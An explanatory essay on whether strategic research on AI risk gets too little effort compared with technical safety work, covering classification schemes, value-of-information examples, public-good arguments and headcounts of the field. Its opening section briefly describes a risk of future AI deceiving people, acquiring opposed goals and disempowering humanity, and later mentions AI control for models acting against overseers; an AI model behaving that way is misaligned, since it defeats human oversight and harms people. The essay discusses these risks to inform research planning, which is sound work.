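# Is strategic research on AI risk under-supplied? How organisations divide effort between strategy and technical work

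## What is strategic research on AI risk, and how does it differ from technical work?

Strategic research on AI risk is the study of how the future of artificial intelligence is likely to unfold and which high-level plans would improve the outcome. Technical research is the study of AI systems themselves, or the mathematics behind them, to make those systems safe or show whether they are. Since at least 2013, some people who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI have thought that strategic research gets too little time and money. Others think it already gets enough, or that it is too hard to do well. Judging between these views requires knowing what counts as strategic research, and authors disagree about that.

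The most prominent risk in *A summary of current work in AI governance*, a 2023 overview, is that future AI systems will surpass people at deception and strategic planning, acquire goals opposed to human ones, and permanently disempower humanity. The overview also describes risks that don't depend on hostile AI. Companies and governments might hand so many decisions to automated systems, each pursuing a rough proxy for what people value, that humans gradually lose control. A totalitarian government might use AI to make its surveillance and repression permanent, and a race for military AI might make war between great powers more likely. Some people also expect little time to prepare. In announcing Forethought, a research group that started in mid-2024, its founders said that mostly automated AI research would most likely arrive in two to eight years and that they thought society was unprepared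 for what would follow.

### What the two kinds of work look like

Much technical work now consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* sorts technical organisations under headings such as interpretability (working out what a trained model computes internally), AI control (safeguards meant to work even when a model acts against its overseers) and evals (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). An older, more mathematical example is the 2013 paper "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", which studies programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will too.

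*Macrostrategy research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives several recent examples of strategic work. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project tried to describe in full how human-level AI could arrive. *Gradual disempowerment* is an attempt to scope out a neglected risk. Ryan Greenblatt wrote a post setting out different plans for handling misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended), depending on how much political will there is to deal with it. Strategic research covers both what will happen, as in *AI 2027*, and what to do about it, as in Greenblatt's post. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a mainly technical organisation, so strategic and technical work are not neatly divided between employers.

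### MIRI's division of 2013

The debate relies on two classifications of research. The older one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute and dropped its other activities to focus on research. In its plans for 2013, MIRI (2013) divided its past output into expository, strategic and Friendly AI research.

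Expository research meant writing up clearly what insiders already knew. Much of the thinking about AI risk at that time existed only in conversations among a few experts or in disorganised mailing-list archives, and MIRI counted organising it as research because doing so often required research. This category included survey articles and, in MIRI's view, much of the book on machine superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. Strategic research meant improving the understanding of how technologies will evolve and which interventions available today are most promising. One example was a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of how people predict when AI will arrive and how poor those predictions are.

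MIRI called its technical work Friendly AI research. The goal was to design an AI that could improve itself repeatedly while remaining stable and keeping humane values. MIRI split the open problems into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state crisply, such as how to extrapolate human values, and mathematics problems, which had been stated crisply, such as the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that acts only on proofs has trouble justifying building a successor that reasons in the same system. MIRI hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics problems. It prioritised mathematics for 2013, partly because outside mathematicians could work on a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's views on AI.

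Strategic research was hard to separate from other kinds of work from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote in his review of the institute's year that strategic research involved more novel thought and modelling than expository research, but he called the distinction fuzzy and did not try to apply it for most of the review. The line between strategic and technical work was also unclear. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a long paper by MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how fast an AI might gain ability by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky labelled it an open problem in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser classed it as strategy. Both labels are defensible, because the paper concerns the dynamics of a self-improving machine and also bears directly on how much warning people would get.

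MIRI's scheme is also dated, and "technical research" is a better general term than "Friendly AI research". Taken literally, Friendly AI research is a search for one kind of design, whereas most technical work today involves testing language models, securing them or studying their internals. In 2025, about 8 of the 620 full-time equivalents in technical work were in "agent foundations", the heading in McAleese's list that covers MIRI's own technical programme.

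### Convergence Analysis's ladder of 2019

The other classification comes from Convergence Analysis, a group founded to do strategy research on existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). *A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) orders research by how directly it guides action. One starts from values, derives a high-level goal, looks for the plan that best serves it, works out how to execute the plan, and then acts. The paper adds two supporting kinds of research that inform every level.

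| Level or supporting kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values research | What should we value? | Whether a goal such as minimising existential risk follows from one's ethics |
| Strategy research | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How to divide resources among existential risks, given their size and timing |
| Tactics research | Given the plan, how should we execute it? | How to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI |
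| Implementation | (action) | Changing the opinions of key people; building up research capacity |
| Informing research | What is the world like? | How large each risk is, and when it might arrive |
| Improvement research | How can we do the other research better? | What role intuitions should have in moral philosophy |

"A Case for Strategy Research" defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". "High-level" here refers to distance from action, not to quality or importance. The paper calls this work AI strategy when the goal is to reduce existential risk from AI in particular.

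The definition of strategy research is loose. Choosing a plan for dividing money among risks requires some idea of how big the risks are, and finding that out is informing research. Rozendal and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow sense of strategy research, which covers only the construction of plans, from a broad sense, which also includes the informing and improvement work done for its sake. They prefer the broad sense. They also concede that a single project can belong to several classes. For example, research on how to build prudent national AI policies may both inform high-level strategy and settle tactical questions of policymaking. When a commenter objected to the tidy downward sequence, they agreed that it simplified a good deal and that the real process runs back and forth.

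Rozendal and colleagues used the ladder to argue that existential risk reduction needed more strategy research, and the same article explained why Convergence itself existed. The ladder suits that argument because it makes tactics and action come after strategy, but it is still useful if one doesn't accept the conclusion.

Convergence's scheme has no separate level for technical research. An experiment on a language model might count as implementation, since Rozendal and colleagues allow that carrying out a plan can consist of doing more research. It might also count as informing research, if its purpose is to learn how hard it is to make AI safe. MIRI's scheme classifies research mainly by whether it studies the machine or the future, while Convergence's classifies it by what the answer is for. Much of the confusion over how to classify particular work comes from people switching between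 these two principles without noticing.

### The four components of strategy research

In 2020 Convergence Analysis went further and broke strategy research into four components.

Mapping the space means listing the possible actions and the consequences worth considering, assuming that researchers know few of either at the start. For existential risk, one mapping question is how efforts to reduce the risk might backfire. After listing a few options, researchers can look for others that lie between them, go further in the same direction, or are entirely different.

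Constructing strategies means combining actions and putting them in order. In Convergence's biosecurity example, funding doctoral students, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than they would separately, and their order matters.

Modelling causality means working out what each package of actions would lead to, in words or with numbers, for instance by looking at the results of similar past strategies.

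Prioritising means comparing the packages by expected value, which is how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by its probability. Convergence expects the best strategies to be far better than typical ones. If that is true, this step is worth considerable effort.

The order is only a default, and people may specialise in one component. When a reader asked what was new, one of the writers replied that a good framework often seems intuitive and that spelling it out still helps, which seems fair. The components describe a job, and tactics research has the same four at a smaller scale. For example, a tactics researcher might map ways of approaching possible recruits instead of ways of reducing existential risk.

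### Neighbouring terms

Macrostrategy is strategic research at the broadest scale, on what most affects the long-term future. Bostrom pioneered it, and it was a core focus of the Future of Humanity Institute, his former research group at Oxford, according to the *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good). Rozendal and colleagues take the word to mean the search for crucial considerations, ideas that would overturn a high-level plan if they were true. But they note that the institute also filed its paper on the "unilateralist's curse" under macrostrategy. The curse is that when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic is likely to take it even if it is a mistake. This is a useful warning for several risks, but in their view it is hardly a crucial consideration.

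80,000 Hours uses the term more broadly and says the field has no agreed term. Its guide includes the question of which moral theories are right, which Convergence would class as values research. Forethought calls itself an AI macrostrategy group, and its questions include what rights to give digital beings, how to govern an automated military and who should get the resources of space. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* uses the term more narrowly, only for high-level questions about how to prioritise the next resources available, which is roughly the last of Convergence's four components.

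Cause prioritisation is the study of which problems deserve effort. Rozendal and colleagues divide it into comparisons between problem areas, which overlap with values research, and comparisons between approaches within one area, which overlap with strategy. Muehlhauser described MIRI's strategic research as the part of cause prioritisation that deals with superintelligence.

AI governance research is the hardest to classify. It studies laws, institutions and company practices for AI, and is often closer to a specific decision than strategic research is. *A summary of current work in AI governance* treats strategy as one of four parts of AI governance, alongside work on industry, work on governments and field-building. Allan Dafoe, a leading governance researcher, instead treated governance as part of strategy. Carrick Flynn, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017),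 quotes a draft in which Dafoe divides AI strategy into the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. Dafoe compared the whole to building a city, where different people study the price and strength of steel, the conflicting interests of residents and developers, the master plan, and the by-laws. Rozendal and colleagues define AI governance as AI strategy and AI policy together, but say they are unsure of this definition. Matthijs Maas, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, finds that the field still lacks clarity about many of its key terms.

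Flynn also coined the term "disentanglement research", which cuts across the others, for the work of finding the core concepts and questions in an area where they are still undefined. Flynn meant it as a type of research, like quantitative research, that one could do in any field, but AI strategy needed a lot of it at that stage. The post is now labelled "no longer endorsed", but the term is still in use.

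Forecasting can be classed as either strategic or technical work. *A summary of current work in AI governance* places it under strategy, together with surveys of experts and the public. In Convergence's classification it would be informing research. McAleese has one forecasting category for technical organisations and another for non-technical ones, and lists the research group Epoch AI in both.

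### A case that falls on both sides

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

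The method is entirely technical, requiring software engineering, statistics and controlled tests on real models. The results help show what a model might be able to do if it misbehaved. McAleese accordingly lists METR as a technical organisation, under evals.

The number is mainly used for forecasting, which is strategic work. If the horizon is now H₀ and keeps doubling every d months, it will reach a longer horizon H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months. With invented figures, a one-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about 32 months if it doubled every six months, and in about 21 if it doubled every four. That difference would matter to a funder deciding whether to pay for doctoral students, who need years to train. In its list of crucial questions for longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), Convergence Analysis treats the timeline of AI developments, and how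 far past trends will continue, as questions of strategy. At MIRI, Muehlhauser similarly classed Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", which measured how fast algorithms had improved, as strategic or expository work, although its subject matter was as technical as METR's.

Convergence's broad definition counts measuring the time horizon as strategy research if the aim is to choose a plan, while its narrow definition counts it as informing research. *A summary of current work in AI governance* would put it in a third category, industry-focused governance. It places model evaluations there because they can guide companies' decisions about releasing a model and may become regulatory standards.

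None of these classifications is wrong. An organisation with several teams can be divided by staff, as when McAleese counts the UK's AI Security Institute as 50 full-time equivalents in technical evals and 25 in governance. A single measurement can't be divided that way, so anyone adding up the two kinds of research has to decide beforehand whether to sort by method or by purpose, and then do so consistently.

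## What would show that one kind of research is under-supplied?

Strategic research is under-supplied if moving a dollar, or a year of one person's time, to it from technical work would reduce risk more than leaving it there. Economists have long applied the same rule to research in general. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, wrote that society should put resources into invention until the next unit does as much expected good there as it would elsewhere. He called such calculations "difficult and tenuous" and thought the best anyone could probably hope for was to judge future returns by past ones.

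The rule concerns marginal value, the good done by the next unit of effort, which can differ greatly from the average. The first people to point out that advanced AI might be dangerous may have done more good than any later researcher, yet another paper making the same point would do almost none. The rule also doesn't determine how total effort should be split. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding thinks altruists do far too little research, but separates this claim about the current margin from the question of which kind of work should get most of the effort. Someone could consistently think that the next ten people should go into strategy and that nine in ten researchers should stay in technical work.

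### Why a small headcount proves little

People often infer that a field needs more researchers because it has few. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, mentions that AI strategy was neglected until recently when it argues for further research. But the inference also depends on how productive each kind of work is. Suppose that s people in strategy and t people in technical work together reduce risk by a × ln(s) + b × ln(t), where a and b stand for how much each kind of work matters, and the logarithms mean that each recruit adds less than the one before. One more strategist then adds about a/s, and one more technical researcher about b/t. With 10 strategists and 200 technical researchers, strategy is under-supplied if a is more than a twentieth of b and over-supplied if a is less, so we can't tell which from the headcount alone.

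The formula also wrongly treats the two kinds of work as separate. Much of the value of strategic research comes from redirecting other people's work. A study that made 200 technical researchers 1% more useful would be worth two extra technical researchers for as long as its advice stayed valid. Growth in technical work can therefore raise the value of strategy, but that doesn't mean strategy needs many people, because all 200 researchers can read the same study.

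### A worked example

The value of information is how much it is expected to improve a decision. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, this depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

Suppose a funder has one budget and two programmes to choose from. Programme A develops a new technical safeguard, which does the most good if AI companies will adopt it willingly. Programme B campaigns for rules that would force them to adopt existing safeguards, which does the most good if they won't adopt safeguards willingly. The funder thinks the two cases are equally likely. The table shows how much each programme would cut risk, in percentage points, if it got the whole budget.

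| Programme | First state: companies willing | Second state: companies unwilling | Expected at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without research, the funder picks A and expects 0.6 points.

Suppose research could reveal the true state for certain. Half the time the funder would learn that companies are willing, pick A and get 1.0. Otherwise it would pick B and get 0.8, for an average of 0.9. If returns are linear, so that a programme with 80% of the money does 80% of the good, spending a share f of the budget on research leaves 0.9 × (1 − f), which is at least 0.6 as long as f is no more than a third.

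Real research is rarely so conclusive. Suppose a study will shift the odds by 2:1 towards one state or the other. (Luke Muehlhauser, while at MIRI, estimated how much work an update of that size would take.) If the study favours the first state, that state becomes two-thirds likely, and A is expected to yield ⅔ × 1.0 + ⅓ × 0.2, or about 0.73. If it favours the second, B is expected to yield ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.8, or 0.6. The average is about 0.67, so the study is worth at most a tenth of the budget.

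The study can also be worth nothing. Suppose the funder already thinks the first state is 80% likely (odds of 4:1). A study pointing the other way brings the odds down to 2:1, but A still has the higher expected result, 0.73 against 0.4 for B, so the funder would pick A whatever the study found. B overtakes A only when the first state's probability drops below 3/7, or about 43%, and getting there from 80% takes evidence stronger than about 5.3:1. Certainty would raise the expected result from 0.84 to 0.96, which would justify spending up to an eighth of the budget on it. A confident funder should therefore pay for a study only if it is very powerful.

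Learning exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is would be almost worthless to a donor choosing among recommended charities. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, is almost certainly no better than the leading alternative, so the exact figure would hardly ever change the donor's choice. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates that for the research to be worthwhile, the money at stake would have to be 7 trillion times its cost.

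### Which assumptions drive the result

The shares of a third and a tenth are the most the funder should pay. If the conclusive study costs 5% of the budget, the funder should spend 5% on it.

They also depend on linear returns, which make it best to put everything into one programme. If each programme's effect instead grows with the square root of its funding, the funder would hedge by splitting the money between A and B, so learning the truth would improve the decision less. But diverting money to research would also sacrifice less impact, because the last dollars in each programme add the least. With both effects included, it is worth spending up to about 28% of the budget on research that gives certainty, but only about 4% on the 2:1 study. At 80% confidence, the 2:1 study, which is worthless under linear returns, justifies about 1% because the funder can respond to weak evidence by moving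 part of the money.

The example takes the list of programmes as given, which makes strategic research look less useful than it might be. A study could find a programme C that cuts risk by 0.9 points whether or not companies are willing. Finding C would be worth as much as perfect information about whether they are. Convergence Analysis calls this part of strategic research "mapping the space".

Other assumptions overstate the value of research. In the example, the study finishes at once, so neither programme loses anything by waiting, and running a programme teaches the funder nothing. Askell (2019), in *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, argues that between two interventions of equal expected value, we should prefer the less tested one because trying it produces evidence. If a few months of programme A would show whether companies adopt its safeguard, the funder may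 not need a separate study. Technical work can therefore be an alternative to strategic research as a source of strategic information.

Finally, the study in the example can't do harm. Under a broad range of conditions, getting more information before acting should not worsen expected results for a single decision-maker facing a fixed world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this guarantee does not hold in game-theoretic settings, where one's choice and the state of the world are not independent. A published finding that one country is close to a military advantage in AI might help a safety funder but also speed up a race.

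### Who would pay for the study?

A study costs the same whether its answer will guide a little money or a lot. *Prioritization when size matters* similarly argues that investigating an opportunity is worth more to donors if a great deal of money could follow a good result. A question about AI strategy may affect the choices of every organisation in the field, so the relevant budget is the combined budget of all of them.

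Suppose five organisations of equal size all face the choice between A and B at equal odds. The 2:1 study is worth up to a tenth of their combined budget. An organisation that counts only the improvement in its own programme will pay at most a tenth of its own budget, which is 2% of the total. If the study costs 5% of the total, the five should buy it together, but none will buy it alone. Economists call this a public good and expect too little of it to be produced when each beneficiary decides separately.

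Arrow gave three reasons why a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in research. Research is risky, its producer can capture only part of the benefit, and a finding costs no more to use a thousand times than once. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose output is used only in other research. Strategic research is similar because its output is used in other people's choices. He also pointed out that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

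Parts of this argument fit nonprofits badly. Arrow was writing about firms that make their money by selling things, and he observed that universities, governments and private individuals had done most basic research for other motives. An organisation that cares only about total risk should count the gains to the other four, and it would not mind paying for the study itself. AI companies are closer to Arrow's firms, since a finding that helps every competitor equally gives the company that paid for it little advantage. For nonprofits and their funders, the more serious obstacles are doubt that others will read and act on the study, funders who judge each grantee by its own output, and the difficulty of estimating a study's value in advance. Arrow thought people were especially likely to undervalue information used to produce more information, and a foundation can make that mistake as easily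 as a firm.

Game theorists have studied how much people leave costly experiments to one another. In the usual model, players choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that may or may not be good, and each can learn from the others' trials. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes a version in which two players take turns. When both can see every result, they stop too soon. With invented figures put into the paper's formulas (even odds that the risky option is good, a 20% chance of success per trial if it is, a net gain per trial equal to its cost, and a discount of 10% a round), the pair gives up after 5 failures in total, while a planner who cared about both players would continue to 7. Adding players doesn't help in the version analysed in *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), where the amount each player experiments never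 rises with the size of the group and sometimes falls.

The shortfall is not inevitable. Renault and colleagues find that players experiment more when they see each other's choices but not the results, because a player who keeps trying may already have succeeded, and that possibility encourages the other. In equilibria where neither player randomises, the pair makes at least as many trials as the planner would and at most twice as many. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, show that even with public results, players can sometimes reach the best outcome if they all threaten to stop experimenting once anyone shirks. They also cite a laboratory experiment whose subjects did not behave that way.

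These games suggest that organisations that publish their findings may do too little strategic research, while those that keep them private may do enough or even too much. The analogy is loose because players in the games want their own payoffs and all face the same risky option, while organisations working on AI risk share some goals and disagree about what the options are.

### Published models of the split

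GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, does the value-of-information calculation for real grants. Brown gives the figures for one such grant in *How does research affect philanthropy?* A $2 million study has a 30% chance of moving $10 million a year, for ten years, from a programme 10 times as good as handing out cash to one 11 times as good. After discounting, the expected gain equals the good done by handing out about $24 million in cash, or 12 times the study's cost. The study is worth funding because the same $2 million spent on the existing programme would do only 10 times as much good as cash. The margin is thin, since at a 20% chance the study would do only about 8 times as much good as cash, and the existing programme would be a better use of the money. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025), in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, say that GiveWell treats the calculation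 as only one input to its decision.

Brown puts research and evaluation at 10–20% of the funding GiveWell directs. GiveWell says it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, specifically to improve later funding decisions. That is roughly a tenth of the $400 million or more it reports directing in a year.

*Finding before funding* reports a much higher share, based on more than 300 million simulations of a funder who first pays for research projects and then spends the rest on the best intervention available. For budgets of $100 million or more, the best plan put at least 52% into research at the start. At $1 billion, the share rose to 64–72%. Across the simulations, the average quality of new interventions ranged from 10% to 110% of that of the best existing one. A commenter objected that this range was generous, because the best existing interventions are extreme outliers and new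 ones may be less than half as good on average. The reply accepted that the assumption should be tested against historical data.

Even if the assumption holds, the result has little bearing on strategy, because "research" in these simulations means developing better interventions, as earlier researchers did with vaccines and bed nets. The closest equivalent in AI safety is technical research. According to the same post, only 1.6% of GiveWell's grant funding since 2014 went to projects with a research component, far below Brown's figure. The two figures may cover different periods and count different things, but the gap shows that comparisons of research shares are unreliable without a common definition.

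*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the model closest to this question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most of what people can. Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence over how companies and governments develop AGI. Research here includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. With their best guesses, about half the spending goes to each, but they warn that different assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change the split. If influence and research can fully replace each other, nearly all the money goes to research, because it is cheaper under their inputs.

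The model doesn't represent strategic research separately, since it assumes the funder starts with an estimate of everything that matters. Its results still show how valuable it could be to answer one strategic question, when AGI will arrive. If making AGI safe is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of the available capital a year when AGI's median arrival date is 2030, and roughly 5% when it is 2050. A funder who is badly wrong about timing will therefore spend at several times the right rate, or at a fraction of it.

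### Signs of a shortage, and what else could cause them

Nobody can observe the marginal value of strategic research directly, so people look for signs, such as good proposals going unfunded. But unfunded proposals can have other causes. Funders may be short of money for everything, or they may see flaws that the applicants don't. Strategic proposals are also hard to judge in advance, as Arrow's paradox implies, so a funder can reject a good one by mistake even when funds aren't short. A better test is to compare the best strategic proposal a funder rejected with the weakest technical proposal it accepted. If independent judges who know both fields regularly prefer the strategic one, the funder is giving too little to strategic research relative to technical research.

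Vacant posts are weaker evidence. A post may stay open because the salary is low, the contract is short or the employer is waiting for an exceptional candidate. Comparing strategic posts with technical ones on similar terms would remove some of these explanations. A lack of vacancies proves even less, because an organisation that hasn't considered strategic research won't advertise for strategists.

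A decision that is stalled because a question is unanswered is a better sign, provided that someone can name the decision, the decision-maker and the question. Even then, the real cause of the delay may be a disagreement about values, a lack of political support or a wish to put off something unpleasant. The question may also be impossible to answer with any feasible study. An interviewer can test for some of this by asking the decision-maker what they would do under each possible answer. If they would do the same thing every time, they are like the funder who is 80% confident. This sign also misses some of the worst cases, because a funder who is confident but wrong doesn't delay the decision.

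Arrow would have looked for past studies that changed decisions, and GiveWell has funded some. It gave $4 million for a trial of small cash payments to encourage childhood vaccination in Nigeria. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. GiveWell also gave $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme meant to encourage seasonal migration for work. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved, and GiveWell avoided grants that would probably have come to $5 million a year.

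Such a record can still overstate the value of research, because the funder might have changed course anyway. *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, allows for this by counting only the years by which a study brought the change forward. The study's estimated value is proportional to that number, which Rethink Priorities calls extremely difficult to estimate. People also remember the studies that mattered and forget the rest. A good record shows the average value of past studies, but the next one may be worth less because researchers have already settled the most promising questions. GiveWell also has an easier task than anyone studying AI strategy, since it can count vaccinated children within a few years of making a grant.

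The last sign is falling returns to technical work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expects extra work on existential risks to bring diminishing returns and expects more people to join later. If a technical field has grown quickly, its newest members may be adding much less than its first. But returns don't have to fall as a field grows. Cook and Corlouer allow that progress may make further research easier, by opening up problems that many people can work on at once, or may leave only a few hard problems. An apparent decline may also reflect a poor measure, such as a count of papers. And returns to technical work could fall a long way and still be higher than returns to strategy, which may be falling too.

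### Shortages of money, people and audience

Strategic research can be under-supplied because it lacks money, able people or anyone who will act on the results, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

| What is short | What one would expect to see | Likely remedy | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Able people with credible plans take other jobs | More grants, or one funder paying on behalf of many | Training more researchers |
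| Able people | Funded posts stay open on terms that fill technical posts | Training, mentoring and recruiting from nearby fields | Larger grants |
| Audience | Sound studies appear and no decision changes | Studies that decision-makers commission, and researchers who work beside them | More studies |

The shortages can occur together, and one can hide another. Able people may never apply to a field that has no money, so a shortage of money can look like a shortage of able people. A shortage of audience is the biggest problem for the view that strategy is neglected, because another study may then have almost no effect, even if the questions are important and the answers good.

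One example from Rethink Priorities assumes a 90% chance that a project produces a report worth acting on and a 30% chance that the funder then acts, so the project has a 27% chance of having any effect. Making the report certain to be worth acting on would raise that chance only to 30%, while finding a funder twice as likely to act would raise it to 54%.

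## How many people, papers and dollars go to each?

McAleese's September 2025 headcount of AI safety work is still the fullest one public. He counted 620 full-time equivalents in technical work and 489 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance, advocacy and strategy. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If both counts are right, the non-technical share grew from a quarter to 44% in three years.

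McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and settled on a number he calls an intuitive guess. For non-technical organisations that also do other things, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

Part of the growth in McAleese's count since 2022 comes from better searching, because the newer list includes organisations that he missed the first time. His figures for earlier years are less reliable. He assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened, so he counts 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research, compared with about 50 in McAleese's model. Another reader noticed that he had revised his past figures upwards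 each time, and calculated that if the pattern held, the true 2025 number might be 1.5 to 2 times his estimate.

Other readers objected to particular entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while McAleese had 10. He added that many academics work on safety full-time without belonging to a self-described safety organisation. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps only a quarter of them study the governance of very advanced AI. Anthropic has 40 FTEs in the technical table and no entry in the non-technical one, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 each. Apart Research appears twice. McAleese accepted several of these points, and another edition of his count has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

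The largest uncertainty is how many safety staff the AI companies have. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her total as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counts 85 technical FTEs at the first three companies and none at xAI. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where Olson's figure is around 200 and McAleese's is 15. They probably counted different things, since a company can use "safety" for anything from research on future systems to moderating today's chatbot, and Mentat objects that the column doesn't define the term. Replacing McAleese's number with Olson's would raise the technical total to about 900.

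### Three answers from one table

McAleese did not count strategic research separately. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs he counted, 223 are at organisations he labels "governance", including 50 at the European AI Office, and 79 are at advocacy groups such as Pause AI. Most of the rest are under "research", which covers the think tank CSET as well as Forethought.

Regrouping his entries gives a rough idea of how many people do strategic research. Six organisations in his table work mainly on how the future of AI might unfold and what to do about it:

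- Forethought, with 8 FTEs
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, with 5
- Rethink Priorities, with 5
- the AI Futures Project, with 5
- the Transformative Futures Institute, which does foresight research, with 4
- AI Impacts, which studies questions about when and how advanced AI will arrive, with 3

They add up to 30 FTEs. A looser definition would also include Epoch AI's 20 non-technical staff, who track trends in AI, and the 40 FTEs at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The loosest would count all non-technical work as strategic. McAleese published the underlying figures but not these groupings and percentages, which come from simple arithmetic.

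| What counts as strategic research | FTEs | Share of all 1,109 | Technical FTEs for each strategic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mainly strategic organisations | 30 | 3% | 21 |
| The six, plus Epoch AI's non-technical staff and GovAI | 90 | 8% | 7 |
| All non-technical work | 489 | 44% | 1.3 |

People can therefore cite the same table to claim that almost nobody does strategic research or that nearly half the field does. The choice of definition affects the share much more than the errors in the count do. Moving from the narrowest definition to the loosest multiplies the share by 16. If McAleese missed half of the narrow group, that group's share would be about 5% instead of 3%, and if Olson is right about the companies, it would be about 2%.

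I would give the two smaller shares the most weight, because lobbying and enforcing laws are not research into which plans would work.

Even the 3% is approximate. The narrow count overstates research time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which also builds a community and supports other people's work through a fund, and it leaves out strategists at technical organisations, such as Greenblatt at Redwood Research. Sorting by purpose would also include METR, whose measurements are used in forecasts. Adding its 31 FTEs and Epoch AI's 5 technical staff to the 90 gives 126, or 11%.

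People also move between categories without changing what they study. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy, left in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter names Forethought and METR as good places to do such work. McAleese's tables would count a strategist who moved from Coefficient Giving to METR as a technical researcher.

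A small share makes it more plausible that strategic research is neglected, but it can't show that the next person would do more good there than in technical work.

### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Strategic research looks even smaller when measured by papers. A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Using titles and abstracts, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as being about AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

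The classification puts each safety paper in one of 17 subfields:

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |

Eight papers in eight years is one a year, against 82 on interpretability. But these conferences are a poor place to look for strategic research, because their reviewers mostly want new methods, experiments or theorems, while strategists tend to publish reports, essays and blog posts. *AI 2027*, for example, came out as a website, and Greenblatt's comparison of plans as a post. The classification, by its own account, missed reports, posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much safety work appears.

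AI control is an established technical subfield with well-funded teams, yet it has only one more paper than strategy and forecasting. A low count at these conferences may therefore reflect where people publish, or how the model sorted their papers, as much as how many people work in the subfield. The model also assigned each paper to at most one subfield, so a study that measures a dangerous capability and forecasts its growth cannot count towards both.

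The same data help show who is missing from McAleese's headcount. The classifiers searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026, or 16%. By the classifiers' estimate, the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that usually appear in headcounts.

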